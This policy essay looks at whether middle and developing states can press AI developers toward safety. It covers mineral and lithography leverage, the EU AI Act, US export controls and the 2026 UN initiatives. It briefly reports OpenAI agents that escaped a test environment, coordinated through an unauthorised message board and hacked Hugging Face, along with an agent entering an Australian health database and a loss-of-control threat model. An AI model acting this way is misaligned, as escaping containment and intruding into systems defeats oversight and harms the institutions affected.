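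DR Congo has already tried to use its large share of the world's cobalt supply to raise the price, which was very low. It banned cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October. The limit for 2026 is 96,600 tonnes, according to the IEA's *DRC ARECOMS Decision No. 004/2025*. The Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026) found that the price of cobalt hydroxide, the form in which Congo mostly exports it, rose by over 300% during 2025. The Cobalt Institute estimates that the restrictions cut the cobalt available worldwide to 183,000 tonnes, from a total supply of 295,000.

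The policy raised prices, but Indonesia kept producing as usual and supplied more cobalt to the market in 2025 than DR Congo exported. Mining companies also adapted. Semafor's *DR Congo’s cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause* (2026) reports that Glencore produced 39% less cobalt and 19% more copper in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

DR Congo would also find it hard to aim a restriction at American AI companies. China refined about 80% of the world's cobalt in 2023, according to IISD's *Commodity Profile Cobalt* (2026), so most Congolese cobalt goes through Chinese refineries before reaching battery and alloy makers. The largest cobalt mining company, CMOC, is also Chinese.

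Copper is a somewhat stronger case, because data centres need a lot of it for cables and cooling, and new mines are slow to open. Langford (2026) summarises an IEA projection that mined copper will fall about 25% short of world demand by 2035, partly because of AI.

### Cobalt, copper and lithography in the bargaining example

In the earlier example, an agreement is worth 100, the producers' outside option is 60 and the coalition's is 5, so the coalition gets 22.5. Suppose the coalition now threatens to withhold an input for three years if the talks fail, and that:

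- everyone believes the threat
- the producers' outside option shrinks in proportion to the AI computing power they could not add in those three years
- withholding minerals lowers the coalition's own outside option by 1, and withholding lithography machines lowers it by 2, because of lost exports

A one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion. On a generous assumption, it contains 1,000 tonnes of cobalt, mostly in backup batteries and turbine alloys. At $50,000 a tonne, the cobalt costs $50 million, or about 0.1% of the total. If the price of cobalt quadrupled, the campus would cost another $150 million, and the same budget would buy about 0.4% less computing power. The producers' outside option would fall from 60 to 59.8.

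Assuming the campus uses 30,000 tonnes of copper at $12,000 a tonne, the copper costs $360 million. If the price doubles, the campus costs about 0.9% more, and the producers' option falls to 59.5.

For lithography, assume that AI chip output would have grown by 30% a year. Starting from 100 in the first year, it would reach 130 in the second and 169 in the third, for a total of 399. Without new machines, chipmakers can still use the ones they have, so output stays at 100 a year and totals 300. Producers lose a quarter of the chips they expected, and their option falls to 45. If ASML also withheld spare parts and engineers, existing machines would start to fail, and producers might lose half.

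| Threat | Producers' outside option | Coalition's outside option | Coalition's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Cobalt | 59.8 | 4 | 22.1 |
| Copper | 59.5 | 4 | 22.3 |
| New lithography machines | 45 | 3 | 29 |
| New machines, parts and engineers | 30 | 3 | 36.5 |

A threat helps the coalition only if carrying it out would hurt the producers more than the coalition. Carrying out the cobalt and copper threats would hurt the coalition at least as much as the producers, so making them leaves the coalition slightly worse off.

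DR Congo's 73% share of cobalt supply indicates how much it could disrupt cobalt buyers as a whole, and AI companies are a tiny part of that group. When cobalt becomes scarce, carmakers switch to batteries without it, which leaves more for buyers who are barely affected by the price. By contrast, if ASML stopped shipping a machine, a chipmaker could not get one by outbidding other buyers.

The estimate for lithography is probably too high, because AI companies could outbid phone makers for the remaining chip capacity. But even if producers lost only half as much as the table assumes, threatening to withhold new machines would give the coalition about 25, which is still more than it gets without a threat.

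### Sites, power and money

AI developers need electricity quickly, and many countries have some to offer. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), an essay by a Carnegie Endowment researcher, lists renewable power in Australia, Scandinavia and Iberia and nuclear power in France and Finland. The Gulf states offer both money and cheap energy. But this abundance weakens each host's position because a developer that dislikes the terms in Norway can go to Abu Dhabi, or stay in the United States, where most of the compute already is. To strengthen their position, dozens of countries now competing for the same investment would have to agree on common terms.

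A finished data centre gives its host more influence than a planned one, because the owner cannot move it. The host could tax it, inspect it or switch off its power. But if one government did that, developers would probably avoid the country afterwards, and its economy may depend on the site's services.

States could buy a small say in an AI company. Forethought, an Oxford research organisation, suggests that states buy shares in AI developers in return for guaranteed access. Investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), so a 1% stake would cost nearly $10 billion. Norway or the Emirates could afford that, but it is more than Barbados produces in a year.

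### Europe's market and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this category. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or, as a last resort, ordering a model off the market.

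A developer will comply with an EU rule if complying costs less than giving up its European sales. Suppose it expects to make $10 billion a year in the EU. It would accept tests that cost $200 million, and since it only has to test a model once, customers elsewhere would benefit too. But it would refuse a limit on training that cost it $15 billion worldwide. The EU therefore has considerable leverage to impose cheap rules and much less to impose expensive ones. A developer can also release a model in Europe later than elsewhere, or not at all.

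From April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, it was unclear whether the EU's AI Act covered a model that Europeans could not buy, even if someone used it to attack computers in Europe. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research and testing before release. A government that regulates sales has little hold over a model that stays inside the company, though such a model may be dangerous too.

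Europeans got a promise of access anyway. According to The Next Web (2026), euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in systems that European banks use. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that once enforcement began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed. Weeks later, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It is unclear whether the legal threat, the publicity or Anthropic's interest in European customers contributed most to the offer.

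### Workers, users and votes

AI developers have hired people in Kenya, India and the Philippines to label data, but they can easily move this work elsewhere. In 2022 the contractor Sama ended a contract under which Kenyans labelled harmful text for OpenAI, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT later that year. Developers have also already collected most of the public web, so withholding text now would have little effect. Data that only governments hold, such as health records, may be worth more, but few developers would accept safety rules to get it.

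Users are worth more over the long run, especially in India. Anthropic has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 employees of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services across 56 countries. But a government that shuts out foreign AI also deprives its own firms of it, and most countries have no equivalent of their own.

Votes have the least effect on what developers can do. A developer can train and sell a model without anyone's vote, whereas a seabed mining company needed legal title that most states would recognise. The American and Chinese governments still want other countries to adopt their technology and support them in international bodies. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department invited companies in March 2026 to propose complete packages of American AI for export. Since both governments want partners,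 a state may get better terms from one by talking to the other.

### What producers can withhold

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards for general use. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), to comply, the company had to switch off both models for everyone. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but considered the bypass minor.

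Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told reporters there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. American and EU officials discussed a trusted-partner scheme, but the United States made no commitment. In the same month, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The Europeans do not seem to have made access to the models a condition of joining.

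The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, and more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Fable returned on 1 July, but Mythos stayed restricted. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic's offer. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not get the newer version, 5.1, and that neither did Britain's AI safety institute, which had been among the first outside the United States to test the original. The Commerce Department can cut off access again.

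The episode is not a clear example of bargaining. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argues that officials plausibly wanted to stop everyone, Americans included, from using Fable, and chose export controls because they were available. Leicht draws a bleaker conclusion, that other countries had so little power that the United States could cut them off by accident. Either way, the government needed only an afternoon to cut off access, whereas a ban on lithography machines would take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips.

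Chips offer a second form of pressure. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule excludes users with American headquarters or parent companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires a licence for chips going to data centres anywhere that serve Chinese-headquartered companies above a capacity of about 760 H100s.

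The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had been using data centres in Malaysia and Thailand to train models on chips they could not import. Malaysia and Thailand therefore had something these companies needed and could not easily replace. But their leverage over China depended on American chips, and the United States could take it away without either country's agreement.

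In the bargaining example, retaliation lowers the coalition's outside option. Suppose the coalition threatens to withhold new lithography machines, which lowers the producers' option to 45, and the United States threatens to cut off models and chips in return. If that lowers the coalition's option from 3 to −10, meaning that it would lose more than it would gain outside the deal, its share falls back to 22.5, the same as if it had made no threat.

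Cutting off customers also costs producers sales and gives other countries a reason to build or buy alternatives. The United States has backed away from some broader controls. It stopped enforcing a worldwide chip-licensing plan in May 2025 after protests from industry and allies. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft that would have made even close allies invest in American data centres before buying large numbers of chips, though Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) found no official reason for the withdrawal. Chip buyers seem to have some influence when Nvidia wants their business. But the exclusion in the November rule shows how the government can keep much of that business and still control who uses the chips.

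### What middle powers are advised to do

Most proposals for using these assets are aimed at middle powers, meaning fairly rich or large states other than the United States and China. Forethought's plan is mainly for Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These states would keep supplying chips and equipment in return for access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refused, they would threaten to supply China instead. Later, as a guarantee, they would demand the means to disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

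Threatening to sell chip equipment to China would improve these states' outside option, since China would be an alternative source of models. But Forethought admits that such sales are far outside current politics, and the governments concerned rely on American protection. The sales could also backfire as a way to win safety rules, because they would help China catch up and give the United States another reason to hurry.

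Leicht's usual advice is more modest. He thinks middle powers should import frontier AI and host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. He also advises them to plan for developers raising prices, rationing computing power when it is scarce, or cutting off supply. Using several suppliers helps against the first two. Against a cut-off, he recommends secure domestic computing for the most sensitive work and a weaker fallback model, such as Mistral's, from a dependable ally.

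After the June order, Leicht worked out what full independence would take. He proposes a jointly owned frontier developer, with the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. Chips and data centres would take $275 billion to $300 billion, staff about $65 billion, and payments to keep the support of voters and industries about $80 billion. To stop the United States from blocking the project's chip purchases, members would threaten to withhold lithography machines and materials. They would use most of their leverage to be allowed to keep buying American chips. Leicht expects governments to do none of this, and he thinks the United States would try to buy members off one at a time.

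Chatham House describes four paths. States can specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has, or align with one of the two powers, as the Emirates did. They can also share resources and bargain together, or hedge by buying from several countries, as Japan does. It warns that a state that aligns with one power is betting that that power will keep providing access, and the June order showed how quickly access could end even for a close ally.

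Nearly all of this advice is about getting access to the models, and little of it is about making them safer. Forethought is a partial exception, because it also wants middle powers to press for a slower pace and for future systems that would refuse to help a producer crush other countries. Access and safety can conflict, since a government that has promised a steady supply of machines in return for models cannot easily threaten to cut off that supply in a dispute over testing. It may also become less willing to support limits once its economy depends on the next release. But access could serve safety if the deal gave a national testing institute, as well as companies and armies, the right to examine new models before release.

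The advice is also of little use to most governments. Low (2025), in *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly*, recommends that smaller countries find a niche as Singapore has, but concedes that Singapore's wealth and position are exceptional. Kenya and Barbados have no lithography machines to trade for models, and only a few rich allies of the United States can make the strongest threats. To use those threats to win safety rules, a coalition that included Kenya would first have to persuade the Dutch government to risk one of the country's most valuable companies.

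## What have these states asked for on AI, and what have they obtained?

In September 2026, the leaders of Kenya and the Netherlands signed the same appeal for frontier AI to be tested before release and independently evaluated. The appeal contained no threat to withhold lithography machines or anything else. Since 2024, governments without frontier compute have pursued their aims on AI mainly through appeals, speeches and UN resolutions, none of which binds a producer.

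### What governments asked for in September 2026

Heads of state and ministers mentioned AI in 128 of their 194 statements to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). By 20 November, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, had counted 135 leaders who had raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

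*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the main statements. The most basic request was for a say in making the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said AI would affect every state and called for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had played too small a part in creating. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the role of "mere users".

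Other states wanted the technology itself. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed UN fund for AI skills and infrastructure. The G77 won similar promises on seabed mining in 1982, but they were never carried out.

South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules and tied this to the continent's minerals, which he wants African countries to process themselves. DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa, also linked AI infrastructure to cobalt. Both were asking mainly for a larger share of the value rather than for safety rules. Cobalt also gives DR Congo little leverage over AI companies.

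Pakistan took the calls to slow frontier development seriously, but its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If governments required an international licence for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, OpenAI would have the money and staff to apply, but a Pakistani firm that reached that scale in 2035 would have to ask permission from a body that took much of its technical advice from the firm's competitors. APP's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025) reports that Pakistan's defence minister had said a year before Dar's speech that AI must not become a "technological monopoly".

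A few leaders went further. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused the large technology companies of bypassing the UN and said that failing to regulate them would be an unforgivable omission, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

### Where they disagree

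Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, refused in a statement to surrender the country's "technological future to paranoia". He accepted that states could use AI to wage war, but he put more weight on health care, schools and farming. Three days earlier, Kenya and South Africa had signed the appeal for control of frontier models. African states could easily agree on a common position on access to AI, which all three countries want, but agreeing on limits to its development would be much harder. The Africa Group did not have this problem in 2001, because its members all wanted legal cover for cheap medicines.

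Argentina's position is further from the others. President Javier Milei promised not to regulate in advance and offered limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Two months later Mottley took the opposite view, agreeing that a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and use them according to its own priorities. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with developing countries. India's position resembles its position on the seabed in 1982, when it belonged to the G77 and was also exploring for nodules itself. A country that hopes to train advanced models has reason to be wary of international limits on training. India called the global AI summit it hosted in February 2026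 the AI Impact Summit, whereas Britain had called the first one, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit.

These disagreements do not follow national income. Finland and Kenya want more control over frontier models, while Argentina and Nigeria worry more about losing the benefits. Liberia, one of the world's poorest countries, warned the Security Council against both too much regulation and too little, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

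### The older demands of the G77 and the African Union

Access was also the first thing these states asked for. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, the G77 rejected technological monopolies and asked for technology transfer on fair terms. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, is mostly about skills, data, computing infrastructure and useful applications, though it also covers AI's risks. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund of their own.

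At the UN the G77 speaks as "the Group of 77 and China", so China, a producer of advanced AI, helps to shape the common statements of the largest coalition of non-producers. China's support adds weight when the group asks the United States for technology, but its involvement would probably become a problem if the group wanted limits that also applied to Chinese developers.

*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares government statements at a UN meeting on AI in July 2026. The EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned human rights, but the statement by the G77 and China did not. The paper suggests that governments could make commitments on one recurring theme, universal access to AI together with the ability to set conditions on it.

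### Nine results

The table lists what governments obtained between 2024 and the end of November 2026. A result gets the grade "text" only if non-producers seem to have changed what producers agreed to, and "conduct" only if a producer behaved differently because of it.

| Result | Date | Legal force | The two producers | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two General Assembly resolutions on AI | March and July 2024 | Recommendations | Each drafted one, and both accepted both | Text, at little cost to producers |
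| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Political commitment | Both accepted it | Text |
| UN scientific panel and annual dialogue | Created August 2025, first dialogue July 2026 | The UN must run them, but they can only advise | The United States voted against the panel's membership | Text and agenda |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Can bind only its members | China leads it and the United States is outside | Unclear, since China proposed it |
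| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | None | Neither signed | Agenda |
| Security Council session | 23 September 2026 | None | Both spoke, on opposite sides | Agenda |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Voluntary | Neither signed, but some American companies did | Agenda, and possibly text |
| Bridgetown summit and Call to Action | 23 November 2026 | None | An American diplomat and Chinese experts on the guest list | Agenda |
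| Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | Proposed | Voluntary | No pledge reported | Agenda |

No result earns the third grade. Some of them are only weeks old, so this may change.

### The texts of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it. It encouraged members to make AI safe and trustworthy and to help developing countries benefit from it. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI. The United States and China were competing for the same supporters, and both offered them language on access. The drafts probably contain more on development than either government would have written without an audience of developing countries, but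 the resolutions were not binding, so this was a small concession.

The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 was more useful. The Assembly adopted it as part of the Pact for the Future, a larger declaration. When Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last moment, the Republic of Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, which shows how effective a united African position can still be in a body that decides by vote.

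In the Compact, governments promised to create an international scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue open to every UN member. They also asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for ways to finance AI capacity-building through voluntary contributions. The Compact is not legally binding. The UN could create the panel and the dialogue itself, but the money had to come from others, and the two efforts have had very different results.

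### The panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, setting up the panel and the dialogue. The panel has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity. By the time the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, the United States had turned against the idea. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

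This is a small gain that a coalition can use without a producer's help, because the panel needs only a UN mandate, a modest budget and willing scientists. The panel has no power to inspect a developer or demand its data, so its usefulness depends on what companies and national testing institutes choose to publish.

The panel has already published work that mattered to governments. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, coordinated through a message board they were not authorised to use, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel's brief on the incident came out as the General Assembly opened in September. The Associated Press described it as warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm (Borenstein, 2026, in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). A second brief, in November,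 covered a subject developing countries had been asking about. It found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk! puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. The dialogue is the clearest response so far to the request for a seat, though its purpose, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is to discuss cooperation and share best practices.

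El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the dialogue. Unlike the chairmen of the seabed conference, they had no treaty to draft. They produced a summary of the discussion, which governments were not asked to accept or reject. The second dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

### China's organisation

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organization likely to be based in Shanghai. By July 2026 it had 29 signatories. A standing organisation can put more obligations on its members than an appeal can, but the signatories make up only about a seventh of the UN's membership and do not include the United States.

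Members may get Chinese models, training and equipment on better terms, and perhaps some say over the standards that Chinese companies follow abroad. These benefits would matter to a country such as Kazakhstan, which has a long border with China and no frontier developer. But China proposed the organisation, so it is hard to count it as a concession that non-producers won. The larger benefit to members may be indirect, if the United States offers them more in order to compete with China.

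### Three days in September

On 21 September Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It had 22 signatures from 20 states and the European Commission, as two of the signatories were Finnish. More than half of the states were European. Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories, and there were none from Latin America or the Caribbean. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed.

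The Call has three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

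These demands touch on four of the five parts of a safety regime and leave out limits on training. The signatories also said that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which partly addresses Pakistan's concern. The first demand, for mandatory testing, is weak because companies cannot make testing mandatory for themselves, and neither government with direct authority over the leading developers signed. However, the EU can and does require tests for models sold in Europe.

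President Trump gave the American answer a day later, though he was replying to Guterres and to the whole debate. He told the General Assembly that his government completely rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, which he now calls superintelligence. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. He also compared warnings about AI to failed predictions about the climate.

France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first session specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Britain, the United States and South Korea had earlier convened broader discussions of AI, beginning in July 2023. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) describes the first two of these and the plans for the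 third. All four conveners were rich countries. DR Congo, Liberia and Pakistan spoke as elected members of the Council but had not put the subject on its agenda.

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both spoke. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Developing countries have rarely had such help from the companies they want to regulate, and the drug makers gave them none in 2001.

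The United States did not change its position at the Security Council session on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese news report on the session, reports that he also said rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and states to talk to one another only on the basis of consensus.

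China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took a position much closer to that of the developing countries. He described AI as a shared asset for humanity, warned against "digital hegemony", and asked for more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. China may give up little by taking this position, because Chinese developers already release many of their models openly and criticism of hegemony falls mainly on the United States. China did not sign the Call for Control either.

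The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, which makes it the most powerful forum in the table. But this session was a briefing and produced no binding decision. The United States and China can each veto any such decision.

On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The incident was a stronger argument for rules than most of the speeches in the chamber. Australia learned of the breach only months later, according to The News International. It would have learned much sooner if OpenAI had followed a rule requiring developers to warn affected governments within a week.

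### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a summit on 9 November. The Next Web reported that day that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed. UN News counted 17 states and ten developers on 20 November, and three days later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signatories.

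The companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a campaign group quoted by The Next Web said it lacked teeth. Each company judges for itself what is appropriate, so it would be hard to show that one had broken its promise.

The Paris Call nevertheless has signatures from firms that train frontier models, which the Nordic appeal lacks, but it is unclear whether the call influenced them. OpenAI and Anthropic already let Britain's AI safety institute examine their models. Altman and Amodei had both called for a slowdown in September, and American technology executives had agreed to a voluntary safety code at the White House that month, according to *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Grenada Chronicle. Companies that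 had promised as much to their own president gave up little in Paris. The sharing of incident alerts is the part most worth watching, because Australia's experience suggests that companies do not always warn governments promptly.

Macron has also said that agreeing to the Call's principles should be a condition for access to markets. He did not explain how this would work, and the voluntary text does not provide for it.

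### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN officials had expected about 150 participants, some of them online. More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, safety institutes and civil society took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a report from China's Xinhua agency (谭, 2026). The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts.

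Gill had said beforehand that the discussions would leave out military uses and that no negotiated outcome was planned. The summit instead issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share. Mottley said they supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded the Nordic call.

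Guterres used the occasion to propose a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries in applying these measures. In one published version of his request, he asked governments to develop the framework "within the next year", with independent oversight. In the other, he asked them to "begin discussions" on it, which a single meeting would satisfy. He may well have said both. Gill told reporters that the framework is "not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions.

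Even an optional framework could help governments that now have nothing. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team may not notice when an AI agent breaks into its tax office's computer systems.

Mottley's own proposal was more concrete. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, she said yes, and added that it should be a condition of sale. A small state can do some of this alone. Barbados could probably already order local networks to block a service or write a termination clause into government contracts. But cutting off local access would not stop an agent running in a data centre in Texas from attacking a Barbadian bank, and Barbados would need help from the developer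 or the American government to do that.

Hosting the summit gave Barbados more influence over the agenda than most states its size ever get. Any influence on the text will depend on what governments do with the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke.

### The missing money

The Global Digital Compact's request for voluntary financing led to Guterres's proposal for a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion. At Bridgetown he repeated the proposal, which DR Congo had endorsed in September. Reports on the Bridgetown summit by UN News, Xinhua and Al Jazeera mention no government or company pledges to the fund.

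The $3 billion target is modest by industry standards. At the price of Huawei's Horinger data centre, that sum would buy the equivalent of about 38,000 H100s, less than 3% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Divided equally among the G77's 134 members, that would be about 280 each. A country could use its share to adapt open-weight models and test them in its own languages, as the scientific panel recommends, but it would get no closer to training a frontier model.

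Unlike the ozone fund, the AI fund comes with no condition that would give rich states a reason to keep paying. Developing countries could try to add one. DR Congo, for example, could refuse to apply common testing standards until it had the money for testers, though this might have little effect on American developers. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's vice-chair, Brad Smith, said that AI needed to spread faster in developing countries. Companies have a commercial interest in customers there, and may be more willing to pay for training courses and cloud credits than for a fund that a UN body controls.

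### States in more than one camp

The initiatives have overlapping members. Kazakhstan has signed up to both China's organisation and the Call for Control. The United Arab Emirates also signed the Call, while its largest AI project depends on American chips and companies. In September, Barbados, Brazil, India and Kenya joined the EU, Australia and Canada in a declaration on UN reform, although Brazil and India were not on the Call's original list.

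For now, a state can sign a non-binding appeal and join a Chinese organisation without making incompatible promises. Doing both keeps its access to two suppliers, which is sensible for a government that has seen the United States cut off a model overnight. Support for the appeals is therefore a poor guide to how many of these states would stay in a coalition if membership required sacrifices. If the Call's signatories agreed to bar untested models from their markets, for example, Kazakhstan would have to turn away an untested Chinese model, and the Emirates an untested American one.

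The number of initiatives also strains small foreign ministries, as the African states found when authority over patents spread across several organisations. The UN's second dialogue is due in May 2027, and Switzerland hosts the next global AI summit in June. Japan wants to hold a summit too, and Britain plans to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency next year. Many governments will have to send the same one or two officials to all of these meetings.

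### The talks that leave everyone else out

The United States has refused global governance of AI, but not every kind of agreement. Days after his speech to the General Assembly, Trump met Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, in New York (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Axios reports that after the meeting the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal.

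The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI always under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

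So far these talks have produced no more binding text than the UN's. But the United States needs China's cooperation in a way that it does not need Kenya's or even Germany's, because China trains the only models that come near the American ones. Trump's objection seems to be to giving states without frontier developers a say over American developers.

A deal between the two producers could make other countries safer, for instance if both controlled their most capable hacking models more tightly. But a bilateral incident channel gives other countries no right to be told about incidents. If another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian database, Australia would still depend on OpenAI or the American government to report it.

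## Could a coalition force AI producers to accept limits?

The appeals of 2026 left out limits on training, which producers would resist more than any other part of a safety regime. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed a treaty that would impose such limits on the United States and China from outside. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at practically every mental task.

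*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same team, explains why they think middle powers need a treaty. It assumes that AI will come to do most of the research that improves AI, so the leader's advantage will keep growing. The race then ends in one of three ways: a superpower gains permanent dominance, people lose control of the AI, or a rival starts a war to stop the leader. A middle power could ally itself with a superpower and hope for the best, which the team calls the "Vassal's Wager". But even if its ally won safely, the middle power would have no protection against that ally afterwards. The team is less sure what would happen if progress stalled before AI could automate its own research.

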